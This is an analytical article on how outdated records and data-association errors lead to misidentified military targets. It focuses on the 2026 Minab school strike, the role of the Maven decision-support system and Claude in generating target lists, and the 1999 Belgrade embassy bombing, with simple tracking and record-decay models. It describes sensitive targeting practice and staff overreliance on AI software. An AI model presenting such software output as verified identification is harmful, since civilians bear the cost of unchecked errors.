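# How flawed world models produce harm in automated target identification

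## How a target is identified, and how often the identification is wrong

Military targeting is how an armed force decides what to attack, when, and with which weapon. Target identification is the step that determines what a person, vehicle or building is, and so whether the laws of war permit an attack. People once did this with maps, photographs and binoculars, but software now does a growing share of it. The software picks out vehicles in drone video, merges reports from many sensors onto one map, and ranks candidate targets for an officer to approve. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the US campaign that began on February 28, 2026.

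Guided weapons usually hit the point they are aimed at, but as Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, this precision does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target.

The attacker's beliefs about the place are part of a world model, which is everything that a targeting process or an AI agent currently treats as true about what is where. Its parts are stored in different places, such as a database row, a radar record, the weights of a trained network, or an analyst's memory that fighters used a certain road last week, and they can contradict one another without anyone noticing. A wall map with pins in it is a world model in this sense, but not in the narrower sense that machine-learning researchers often use. They mean a network that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action, so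 that a program can try out plans before acting.

The nearest military term to "world model" is "common operational picture", the shared display of forces and threats that commanders work from. A world model is broader because it also includes assumptions that nobody enters on the display. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) note in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* that many US military networks focus on enemy and friendly combatants, and they recommend adding civilians and humanitarian organisations. A display that leaves these groups out can mislead commanders even if every entry on it is correct.

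### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a pickup truck outside a walled house. Sensing records only the brightness, direction and timing of the light that reaches the camera, so it captures nothing about people under a roof or a tarpaulin. Detection is the judgement that some of the resulting pixels show an object worth attention. Analysts used to make this judgement by watching the video, but now a computer-vision model (a network trained on labelled images) often makes it first.

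In tracking, software or an operator judges that the truck in this frame is the same one seen in the last frame or reported by another sensor, and links the successive readings into a track, the running record of one moving object. Classification then assigns the object a type. A vision model can label something a "truck" from its appearance, but "car bomb" describes a vehicle's purpose, so that label generally rests on something outside the image, such as an informant's report or the reputation of the house.

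The beliefs described so far concern a scene that someone is still watching. In a target database, an analyst records a location, its function and the supporting intelligence, and the record stays the same until somebody changes it. Anyone who relies on the record later is also assuming that the place is still what it was on the day of entry. Klare reports that US Central Command's preliminary assessment of the February 2026 strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, suggested that this assumption was wrong.

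Target vetting should catch such errors. Before a strike, analysts check that the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current, and compare the location with the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. If they do this properly, they add a further belief that the earlier beliefs about the target can still be trusted.

An officer with strike authority decides whether to approve a strike. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes how this worked in the US-led air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. The officer had to decide whether the team could positively identify the target and whether the expected harm to civilians was proportional to the military gain. Positive identification meant "reasonable certainty" that the target performed a function for the enemy. Analysts studied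 the pattern of life around the target, meaning who came and went and when, and estimated how many civilians the strike would kill or wound. A legal review came last. Approval therefore adds a judgement about law and civilian harm, but few new facts about the target.

The strike also depends on whatever is at the aim point still being what the officer approved. A crew can still act on evidence that it is not. Before one strike in Mosul in March 2017, operators twice called off the weapon's release because civilians had entered the frame.

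After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment. Working mostly from video, they record what the weapon hit and with what effect, and their finding enters the world model as a fact. If they share the false belief that led to the strike, they record the mistake as a success. In July 2016 a US special operations task force bombed three "staging areas" at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported 85 ISIS fighters killed. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where villagers were sheltering for the night, and had killed more than 120 of them.

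Few strikes in that war went through all of this without time pressure. Militaries distinguish deliberate strikes, planned and vetted over weeks or months, from dynamic strikes, identified and carried out within minutes or hours. Dynamic strikes made up the overwhelming majority of the air campaign against ISIS, and the teams running them often relied on an impromptu look at a video feed. At the sites Khan's newspaper visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in dynamic strikes.

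### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Software can take either of two roles in this process. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve.

United Nations talks on military AI have concentrated on autonomous weapons, and many participants have treated a human decision to fire as the main safeguard. Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian casualties, disputed this in a report for the research organisation CNA (2018). Soldiers who made the final decision had repeatedly killed civilians by mistake. In Afghanistan, human judgement reduced civilian casualties when it was exercised earlier, while there was time to learn what normal life in an area looked like. Lewis therefore wanted the talks to cover software that contributes to targeting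 without making the final decision. On his argument, a human decision to fire may still have value, but it comes too late to correct a mistaken understanding of the situation. The argument applies directly to the software US forces now rely on.

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support platform that the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by sorting drone footage. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The platform combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. When a vision model finds a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears on the user's screen.

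The user decides whether the label is right and whether to pursue the target. An algorithm then ranks the available aircraft or other weapons. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack, and watches the result on the same screen. Software does most of the detection and much of the first classification, and people validate and approve targets using information it has assembled.

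Large language models, general-purpose systems trained on very large bodies of text, let users question all this in ordinary language. They can suggest what an adversary intends, propose courses of action, and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. According to Klare, commanders can also generate target lists by category and rank them by strategic importance, and after an attack the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. A mistaken damage report could then shape the next round of targets before anyone questions it. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used in this role, but the Pentagon moved to replace it after a contract dispute in 2026.

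Maven clearly speeds up targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sources disagree about whether human checking keeps up. CSIS holds that the platform speeds decisions without sacrificing rigour, because reviewing an AI label is quick and straightforward. Critics cited by Klare fear automation bias, in which reviewers accept the machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Neither side gives an error rate for labels that a person has checked, which is needed to settle the dispute.

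### Misidentification and collateral damage

Attacks accidentally harm civilians in two main ways, which call for different responses. In misidentification, the attacker strikes a person or object, mistakenly believing it is a lawful target. In collateral damage, the target is lawful, but the strike also harms people near it.

Lewis and Ilachinski further divide misidentification into misperception and misassociation. Misperception means reading a threat into someone's appearance or behaviour. In May 2011, US soldiers in Kunar Province, Afghanistan, saw figures digging on a ridge near a position from which the soldiers had been attacked, one of the figures apparently with a slung weapon. The soldiers opened fire, but the figures were girls cutting grass with sickles. One girl was killed and four were wounded. Misassociation means attaching correct information about a real target to the wrong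 person or thing, as when a drone crew tracking a fighter's car starts following a different car without noticing.

Collateral damage can occur when civilians are inside a building that looked empty, or walk into the area after the weapon's release. The weapon may also miss, or set off explosives stored at the target. A single strike can involve both misidentification and collateral damage. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) explains that in the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the US military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and also failed to see children outside the frame of the video.

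A smaller warhead or a wider camera view can spare bystanders, but it does little to protect a family whose own car has been mistaken for a valid target. Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, yet the number of incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute the failure to commanders' assumption that civilians were dying because they were near valid targets, when in many cases the civilians themselves had been mistaken for valid targets.

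### How common misidentification is

The highest estimate comes from Lewis's work on Afghanistan. Starting in 2009, CNA analysts examined incidents there during the war, using operational records and, where available, press and civil-society accounts. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half the incidents, the attackers had misidentified civilians as a target. The 2018 CNA report attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. This is a different measure, because the number of casualties varies between incidents.

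The "half" figure comes from Afghanistan alone, while CNA's full collection covers about 2,000 incidents from several wars. Lewis and colleagues (2024) draw on more than 2,000 cases from two decades and sort the causes by type of failure: poor communication, poor knowledge of civilian life, false assumptions, and precautions that nobody considered. Several of these typically occur in the same incident, so a newer share for misidentification can't be calculated from these categories.

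For Iraq and Syria, the main source is the *New York Times* project "The Civilian Casualty Files", which begins with Khan's article. Khan sued for the US military's assessments of reported civilian casualties between September 2014 and January 2018 and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866. The military had judged 216 of them "credible", meaning a strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. According to the military, misidentification contributed to 4% of these cases, or about nine of the 216.

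The newspaper's reporters then visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact point of impact along with survivors or witnesses. At the sites visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The sample is small, and 17% is about six incidents if the total is 35, or ten if it is 60.

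The gap between 4% and one half is probably due in part to how often anyone checked strikes on the ground. In Afghanistan, around 100,000 troops could reach the scene of a strike, and Lewis likened them to sensors in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*. In Iraq and Syria, across all 1,311 assessments, military investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lewis and a colleague had warned that US reports should be expected to systematically undercount misidentifications because so few troops were on the ground.

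Misidentifications are especially likely to go unrecorded because analysts who still believe they struck an enemy headquarters will take a family killed there for dead fighters, whereas a bystander who walks into the frame may be visible on the video. After a January 2017 strike in Mosul killed 16 people in three civilian homes, the military reviewed 82 seconds of footage and rejected the report of civilian deaths. It did not reverse that position until September 2020. At Tokhar, its investigators concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians had been "intermixed" with fighters, which classifies their deaths as collateral damage. Khan's evidence indicates that the strike was a misidentification, and one of the deadliest of the war. Hathaway and Khan (2024), who reread the credible assessments with research assistants for *"Mistakes" in War*, also expect their data to understate mistakes, because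 the data cover only cases in which the military accepted that civilians had probably been hurt.

Some of the difference may be real, though. The Afghan incidents included checkpoint shootings, sniper fire and calls for help from troops under attack, where soldiers had to judge a stranger's intentions quickly. Bombing a city kills more people whom nobody saw, inside buildings or near hidden explosives. The site visits fit a mixture of the two explanations. They found a misidentification rate about four times as high as the official files did, but still well below half of incidents. Misidentification accounted for nearly a third of casualties, which narrows the gap with Afghanistan.

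There is less doubt about who the victims of friendly fire are, because an army knows its own dead and wounded. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties (17%), often because an operator mistook friendly forces for a threat. The victims wore uniforms, and their own side had every reason to know where they were.

These figures are all shares of known harm, so they don't give the chance that a particular strike will hit the wrong target. Estimating that would require knowing how many strikes rested on a false identification, including those still recorded as successes. Nobody can yet separate out AI's contribution either. Investigators for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) asked Central Command about a 2024 strike in Iraq that had killed a student. A spokesperson first said there was no indication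 that AI had played any part, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes for which an official had credited AI.

The war in Iran may leave an even thinner official record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut about 90% of the Pentagon office responsible for reducing civilian harm, according to NPR (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a senator that the military was investigating only one report of civilian casualties in that war, the one from Minab, as Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) recounts.

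## Out-of-date records: the Minab school and the Belgrade embassy

A stale record is an entry that was true when someone made it but has since become false. Such a record appears to have put a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the list of targets that US forces struck on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, so most of what is known about what went wrong inside the US military comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The building's history is more certain, because commercial satellites had photographed it for years.

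### How a base building became a school

The building once belonged to a base of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, according to a New York Times (2026) review of the imagery. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

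Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation that gives slightly later dates. According to Bloomberg, builders had finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch, playground markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, relaying CNN's reporting in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), describes an image from December 2025, two months before the strike, that shows a crowd apparently playing in the yard. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened.

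This information was public. The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) describes archived copies of the website that place the school next to the IRGC compound. The school still had some ties to the base. AP reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name, which serve families close to the IRGC and other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others lived in the town. AP also judged from the imagery that the school and the base still lay within the same outer walls.

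### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning. Staff at the school in Minab decided to send the children home and began phoning parents, and at 10:15 Iranian state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many families had not yet arrived when the first missile hit. According to the incident record that Airwars (2026) compiled from dozens of sources, a teacher who survived said this was at about 11:16 and that a second missile followed less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile struck there. Most accounts describe two missiles, though Iran's education ministry counted three. AP could not verify the number but found that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound.

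The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A video that the New York Times verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and no other country in the conflict uses Tomahawks. The US military's preliminary inquiry reached the same conclusion by March. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and said in July that a conclusive report might never be possible.

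Specific death tolls range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the official total, which Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab county, reduced from 168 in April. It includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. AP reports Airwars' full range as 157 to 168.

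Other figures date from the first weeks or come from the Iranian state. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead when the US opened its formal investigation in March, while Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 had died. Iranian state media later put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. But 168 had earlier been the state's figure for everyone killed, so the larger total may count the adults twice. About 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, which partly explains why early counts were unreliable. The counts by Airwars and the prosecutor deserve the most weight because they are based on named victims. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the people on the prosecutor's list.

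### Was the school the aim point?

In the first weeks, it wasn't clear whether the missile that hit the school in Minab had gone astray during an attack on a naval base or had hit the building its planners chose, which would be a different failure. One source told The Washington Post (2026) that US forces were also targeting an arms depot in the area. The source did not know whether they had hit the school by mistake or had taken it for the depot. Another described initial confusion about why the school was on the target list.

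Later evidence favours misidentification. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon agency that helps develop targets, had labelled the school building itself as a military target when it passed the data to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the US had aimed at the school building. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) notes that the mission rejected the possibility of an accidental hit during an attack on the base.

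The planners may not have known they were attacking a school. But the mission accused the US of recklessness, saying the US knew there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian and failed to do everything feasible to check. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime. The US Defense Department declined to comment on the report.

### A correction that never reached the database

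US forces develop targets from a central store, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes the planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). MARS should automate much of the work, but it is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

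In 2019, an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database. At least two other intelligence databases have never had such a link either, so an analyst could correctly record a change without updating the target record. The note never reached the people who assembled the strike package. A US official told AP that the analyst had recognised the building as a school, and that the people developing targets did not know this. The US military's world model thus contained both the error and its correction, but in different systems, and only the system with the error was used to plan strikes.

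According to The Decoder, the building went through several reviews after 2019 without anyone updating the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He also asked what formal procedures let analysts report doubts about a target, and what review follows when they do. The 2019 note suggests that if such procedures existed, they did not get this doubt to anyone responsible for the target.

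Low priority and a shortage of targeting staff help explain why nobody looked at the site more closely. The DIA had historically ranked Iran's navy below Iran's missiles, and below China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the posts were hard to fill. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. A DIA spokesperson described the assigned analysts' work as thorough but did not directly address the database's flaws or the delay to MARS.

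Accounts of the strike often cite old satellite imagery as part of the explanation too. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence, the entrances and the playground were all there by then. If that age is right, the picture was out of date but still showed the school, which is presumably how an analyst spotted it that same year. Carefully comparing the picture with the database entry would have helped more than a newer picture. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that military experts thought reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military.

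The no-strike list might have stopped the attack despite the false target entry, but that list also has to be kept up to date. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date, and that Hegseth's staff cuts had ended the office's work on updating it. It remains unclear whether the Minab school was ever on the list. If it was missing, two records were wrong about the same building, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

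### The warnings and the approval

CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that senior officers had been warned in general terms before the war that the Iranian target data was old. According to Xinhua, both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that analysts had to update entries on Iran before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated alerts inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that senior officials also received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists.

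In the last stage before the war, Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers for targets. Analysts had little time to update the records, so they began with "high-tier" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most immediate threat to US forces. They left many "lower-tier" entries unchanged, including the Minab site, and some of these entries relied on information a decade old.

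Updating launcher records before building records corrects more errors in the same amount of time, because a mobile launcher can move within the hour, whereas most buildings serve the same purpose for years. But ranking the updates by the threat to US forces leaves out the danger to people who have moved into a building that changed hands. A missile sent there hits them, whereas a missile sent to a launcher's old position may hit empty ground.

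Officers at Central Command then used the DIA's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old data with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite imagery. People briefed on the inquiry told the New York Times in March that investigators did not yet know who had failed to do this, or whether the DIA itself had newer information. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post that nobody had cross-checked the target with the Israeli military, which was fighting alongside the US.

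Normally, reviewers would have checked the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who noticed something odd would have sent the site for a computer-vision check, in which software compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. They did not know whether anyone had requested one. The software best suited to finding a new fence or a painted playground was therefore used only if a person already suspected a change.

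Target vetting is optional under US doctrine, but one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included formal vetting. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmation.

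### What part AI played

People began to suspect AI within days of the strike. Claude was running inside Maven and, according to one report cited by The Decoder, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had also helped start a public debate about AI's role in war. Three accounts have since appeared, each from people with some knowledge of the campaign or the inquiry.

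In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were at fault, but that a common human error was the likelier cause. Albergotti's sources said more firmly that human analysts had overlooked the changes in the imagery or failed to enter them. They said the IRGC complex would have been a deliberate target, taken from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. On this view, more automation might have prevented the strike, since even a simple web search turned up the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target, and pointed to outdated data in Maven.

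CNN's report in July shifted attention from analysts to senior commanders, who had gone ahead despite the warnings, but it did not identify AI as the cause.

In September, according to Torpey, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. The Minab site went into the system with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of hours. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though why they did is unclear. The officials listed this overreliance as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery.

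A spokesperson for Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But after the strike, the company added features to look for the kind of inconsistency that some users had assumed Maven already caught.

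Palantir's denial and the investigators' criticism can both be true. Palantir denied that the software failed at something it was supposed to do, while the investigators criticized people for trusting it to do something else. If Maven had no function for detecting out-of-date entries, it could have worked as designed while its users skipped a check they thought it was performing. Former officials made a similar point about the wider campaign in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), saying that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

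The three accounts are mostly compatible because they concern different points in one sequence. Analysts let a record go out of date and left its correction in another system. Commanders approved the use of a set of records that they knew was old. Staff working in Maven then did not check the individual entry closely enough, some of them believing that the software was checking it.

The stronger claim in Albergotti's headline, that AI was not to blame at all, does not fit Bloomberg's September account, which is the better evidence on the software's contribution. Albergotti's article dates from less than three weeks after the strike, and much of it describes how the US normally handles such a target, whereas Bloomberg's sources had worked on the review of this one. They said Maven had recommended a fixed site, which also contradicts the suggestion that AI-supported software was mostly for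 moving targets.

The school might not have survived even without Maven. The false entry was years older than the war, and reviewers had passed it several times when nobody was rushing them. To hold Maven responsible for the outcome, we would need evidence that staff with hours to spend on the list would have obtained a new image or searched for the address, and nothing published so far provides it.

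It is also odd that users waited for Maven to flag old data when the databases already carried warnings about it. Perhaps the warnings reached senior commanders but not the staff building the list. Or perhaps a general warning about Iranian entries was easy to disregard because it gave no reason to suspect any particular entry. The first would be a fault in communication and the second a fault in the warning's design, so they would need different fixes.

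### The unpublished investigation

The official inquiry could answer several of these questions. Within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which indicated that the US had hit the school. An officer from outside Central Command then led an independent investigation and submitted its findings in April, and Central Command kept them. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

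Officials disagree about the reason for the delay. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the DIA's director later lost his job. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay reflected years of failures across many parts of the system. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would be withheld until after the November 3 elections at the earliest.

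The secrecy does practical as well as political harm. Central Command restricted access to its interviews with people involved in the strike to a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Cohen's sources thought the interviews could have helped those commanders avoid further mistakes. The same databases presumably still contained other entries as old as the one for Minab.

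### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The New York Times compared Minab with the best-known error of NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A US bomber struck the embassy on the night of May 7 and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee on July 22.

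The CIA had proposed the target and had the correct street address, but a guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of the three maps available to the CIA showed the directorate. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position from the pattern of addresses on nearby streets, a method soldiers learn for land navigation. Tenet told the committee that the method gives only an approximate location and should not be used to aim a bomb. It led the officer to the embassy, a large building about 300 metres from the directorate.

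A check against protected sites should have revealed this. But the embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, and the military and intelligence databases still listed it at its old address across the city, even though US diplomats had visited the new building. When reviewers looked for embassies near the aim point, they found none. Tenet said that a correct entry would have exposed the error. He told the committee that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

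In the days before the strike, one intelligence officer came to suspect that the building was not the directorate's headquarters and raised this with military staff in Europe. The officer did not know that it was an embassy, and the target was not removed.

In June 1999, the US diplomat Thomas Pickering went to Beijing to explain that the embassy bombing was an accident, but the Chinese government rejected the explanation as unconvincing. Tenet's testimony comes from the agency that made the mistake, so it deserves some of the same caution as US officials' statements about Minab.

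If Tenet's account is right, out-of-date records contributed to the two strikes in different ways. In Minab, the planners had the right coordinates for the building they meant to hit, but an out-of-date record presented it as a target after it had become a school. In Belgrade, the planners knew what the arms agency did but used a bad method to locate it, an error that database maintenance would not have prevented. The out-of-date record there was the embassy's, and it disabled the check that should have caught the error. An out-of-date record can therefore cause harm in either a list of targets or a list of protected sites.

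In both cases, someone in the US government had the missing information. Diplomats knew where the embassy was, and an analyst knew that the Minab building had changed. But the reviewers checked databases that contained neither fact.

### How quickly a target list goes out of date

A simple model gives a feel for how many such errors an old list may contain. Suppose that each site on the list has a constant 1% chance per year of changing its use, whatever happens at the others. The 1% is an invented figure. After one year, 99% of the entries are still right. After two years it is 99% of 99%, and after ten years about 90.5%. If change can come at any moment during the year, the chance that a record of age *t* years is wrong is

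P(wrong) = 1 − exp(−*r* × *t*),

where *r* is the yearly rate of change, here 0.01, and exp is the exponential function. For a ten-year-old record this gives 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

| Years since the last observation | Chance that the entry is wrong | Wrong entries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 20 | 18.1% | 181 |

A rate that looks negligible for any one site thus produces 95 wrong entries in a list of 1,000 that nobody has checked for ten years. These errors would not all lead to strikes on schools, because some of the changed sites would be empty and others would have passed from one military use to another. The true rate is unknown, and it surely differs between a dug-in missile base and an office building on the edge of a town.

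Changes may also come in groups, which the model does not account for. Shajareh Tayyebeh was one of more than 30 schools under the same name. If others also took over buildings from neighbouring bases, a single Iranian state policy would have made several target records false. An analyst who found one false record would then have reason to look for the rest.

Reviewing old entries helps only if reviewers use new information. Suppose they reread the files for the 1,000 ten-year-old entries. The file on a base that has since become a school contains the same text and old photographs as it would if the site were still a base, so it passes review just as easily. All 1,000 entries pass, including the 95 that are wrong.

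Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(changed | passed) = P(changed) × P(passed | changed) / P(passed).

The bar means "given that". Changed sites are as likely to pass as sites overall, so the last two terms cancel and the probability stays at 9.5%, no matter how many times someone rereads the file. Rereading can catch other faults, such as a mistyped coordinate or an internal contradiction, but it cannot reveal a change at the site if nothing in the file reflects it.

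Now suppose the reviewers obtain a new image of every site, and these images reveal nine in ten changes with no false alarms. The reviewers find about 86 of the 95 wrong entries, leaving nine or ten among the roughly 914 that pass, so the error rate falls to about 1%. Checking the same images again would probably help less, because whatever hid the remaining changes the first time would still hide them.

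Rereading a record can make matters worse if each review puts a new date on the entry. A record revalidated in 2025 appears current even if nobody has looked at the site since 2015, so analysts short of time will refresh other records first. The model must therefore measure a record's age from the last observation of the site. The analyst's 2019 note was such an observation, and it was correct, but the reviewers who later revalidated the Minab site used a record that did not include it.

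## Attaching the wrong identity to what a sensor sees

A live sensor avoids the problem of old records because it measures the world as it is now, but a radar echo doesn't identify the object that reflected it. Software or an operator has to decide which object each reading, code or report belongs to, a step engineers call data association. If they get this wrong, the world model can contain an error, such as a climbing airliner labeled as an attacking fighter, even if every measurement is recent and accurate.

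### How readings become a track

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an aircraft once every ten seconds. The tracker, the software that links these readings, estimates that the aircraft is 40 km away and approaching at 200 metres per second. It first predicts that the aircraft will be 38 km away at the next sweep. (These figures are invented.)

The prediction can be wrong because the aircraft may speed up or slow down, and the radar reading has errors too. Suppose the typical error, or standard deviation, is 150 metres for the prediction and 100 metres for the reading. If the two errors are independent, the typical gap between prediction and reading is √(150² + 100²), or about 180 metres. The tracker accepts readings only within a region around the predicted position, called a gate. A gate of three standard deviations extends about 540 metres from the prediction. The tracker treats a reading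 outside the gate as noise or a different object.

Now a reading arrives at 38.2 km. It lies inside the gate, so the tracker assigns it to the track and updates its estimate, moving part of the way from the prediction towards the reading:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction).

The weight *K* depends on how uncertain each number is. Here it is 150² / (150² + 100²), or 0.69, so the new estimate is about 38.14 km. The tracker uses this estimate to make its next prediction. This is a simple form of the Kalman filter, a standard tracking method.

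Assignment is harder when aircraft fly close together. Suppose a second track has a predicted distance of 38.3 km, and the sweep returns readings at 38.2 and 38.6 km. The 38.2 km reading is closer to the second track's prediction than to the first's, but assigning it to the second track would leave the first with only a reading outside its gate. A tracker that matches both tracks together therefore assigns 38.2 km to the first and 38.6 km to the second. This is only the most likely pairing, and when two paths cross, the wrong pairing can fit as well as the right one.

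Later readings may not reveal a swap, because the tracker now starts each prediction from the wrong aircraft's position, and that aircraft's next reading falls inside the gate. The position estimate stays precise, but a label an operator attached earlier, such as "friendly," is now on a different aircraft.

### Codes, track numbers and coordinates

A track gives position and speed, so identity has to come from somewhere else. One source is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or missile battery sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Any aircraft, including an airliner, can reply in Mode III, whereas Mode II is military. Operators still have to work out which aircraft answered, and may do this with a range gate, which accepts only replies from a chosen distance.

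Ships and aircraft that share data use track numbers to refer to the same object. This works only while they all use the same number for it, and a number that one ship has dropped may soon be assigned to another object. For targets on the ground, coordinates similarly connect a report about a building to a point where a sensor can be aimed. The sensor will be aimed at the right point only if its own position and direction are measured accurately.

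A rough formula shows how much depends on the association. Let *a* be the chance that a military code really came from the aircraft under suspicion, *p* the chance that an aircraft sending that code is a fighter, and *b* the chance that this aircraft is a fighter if the code came from elsewhere. Then

P(fighter) = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *b*.

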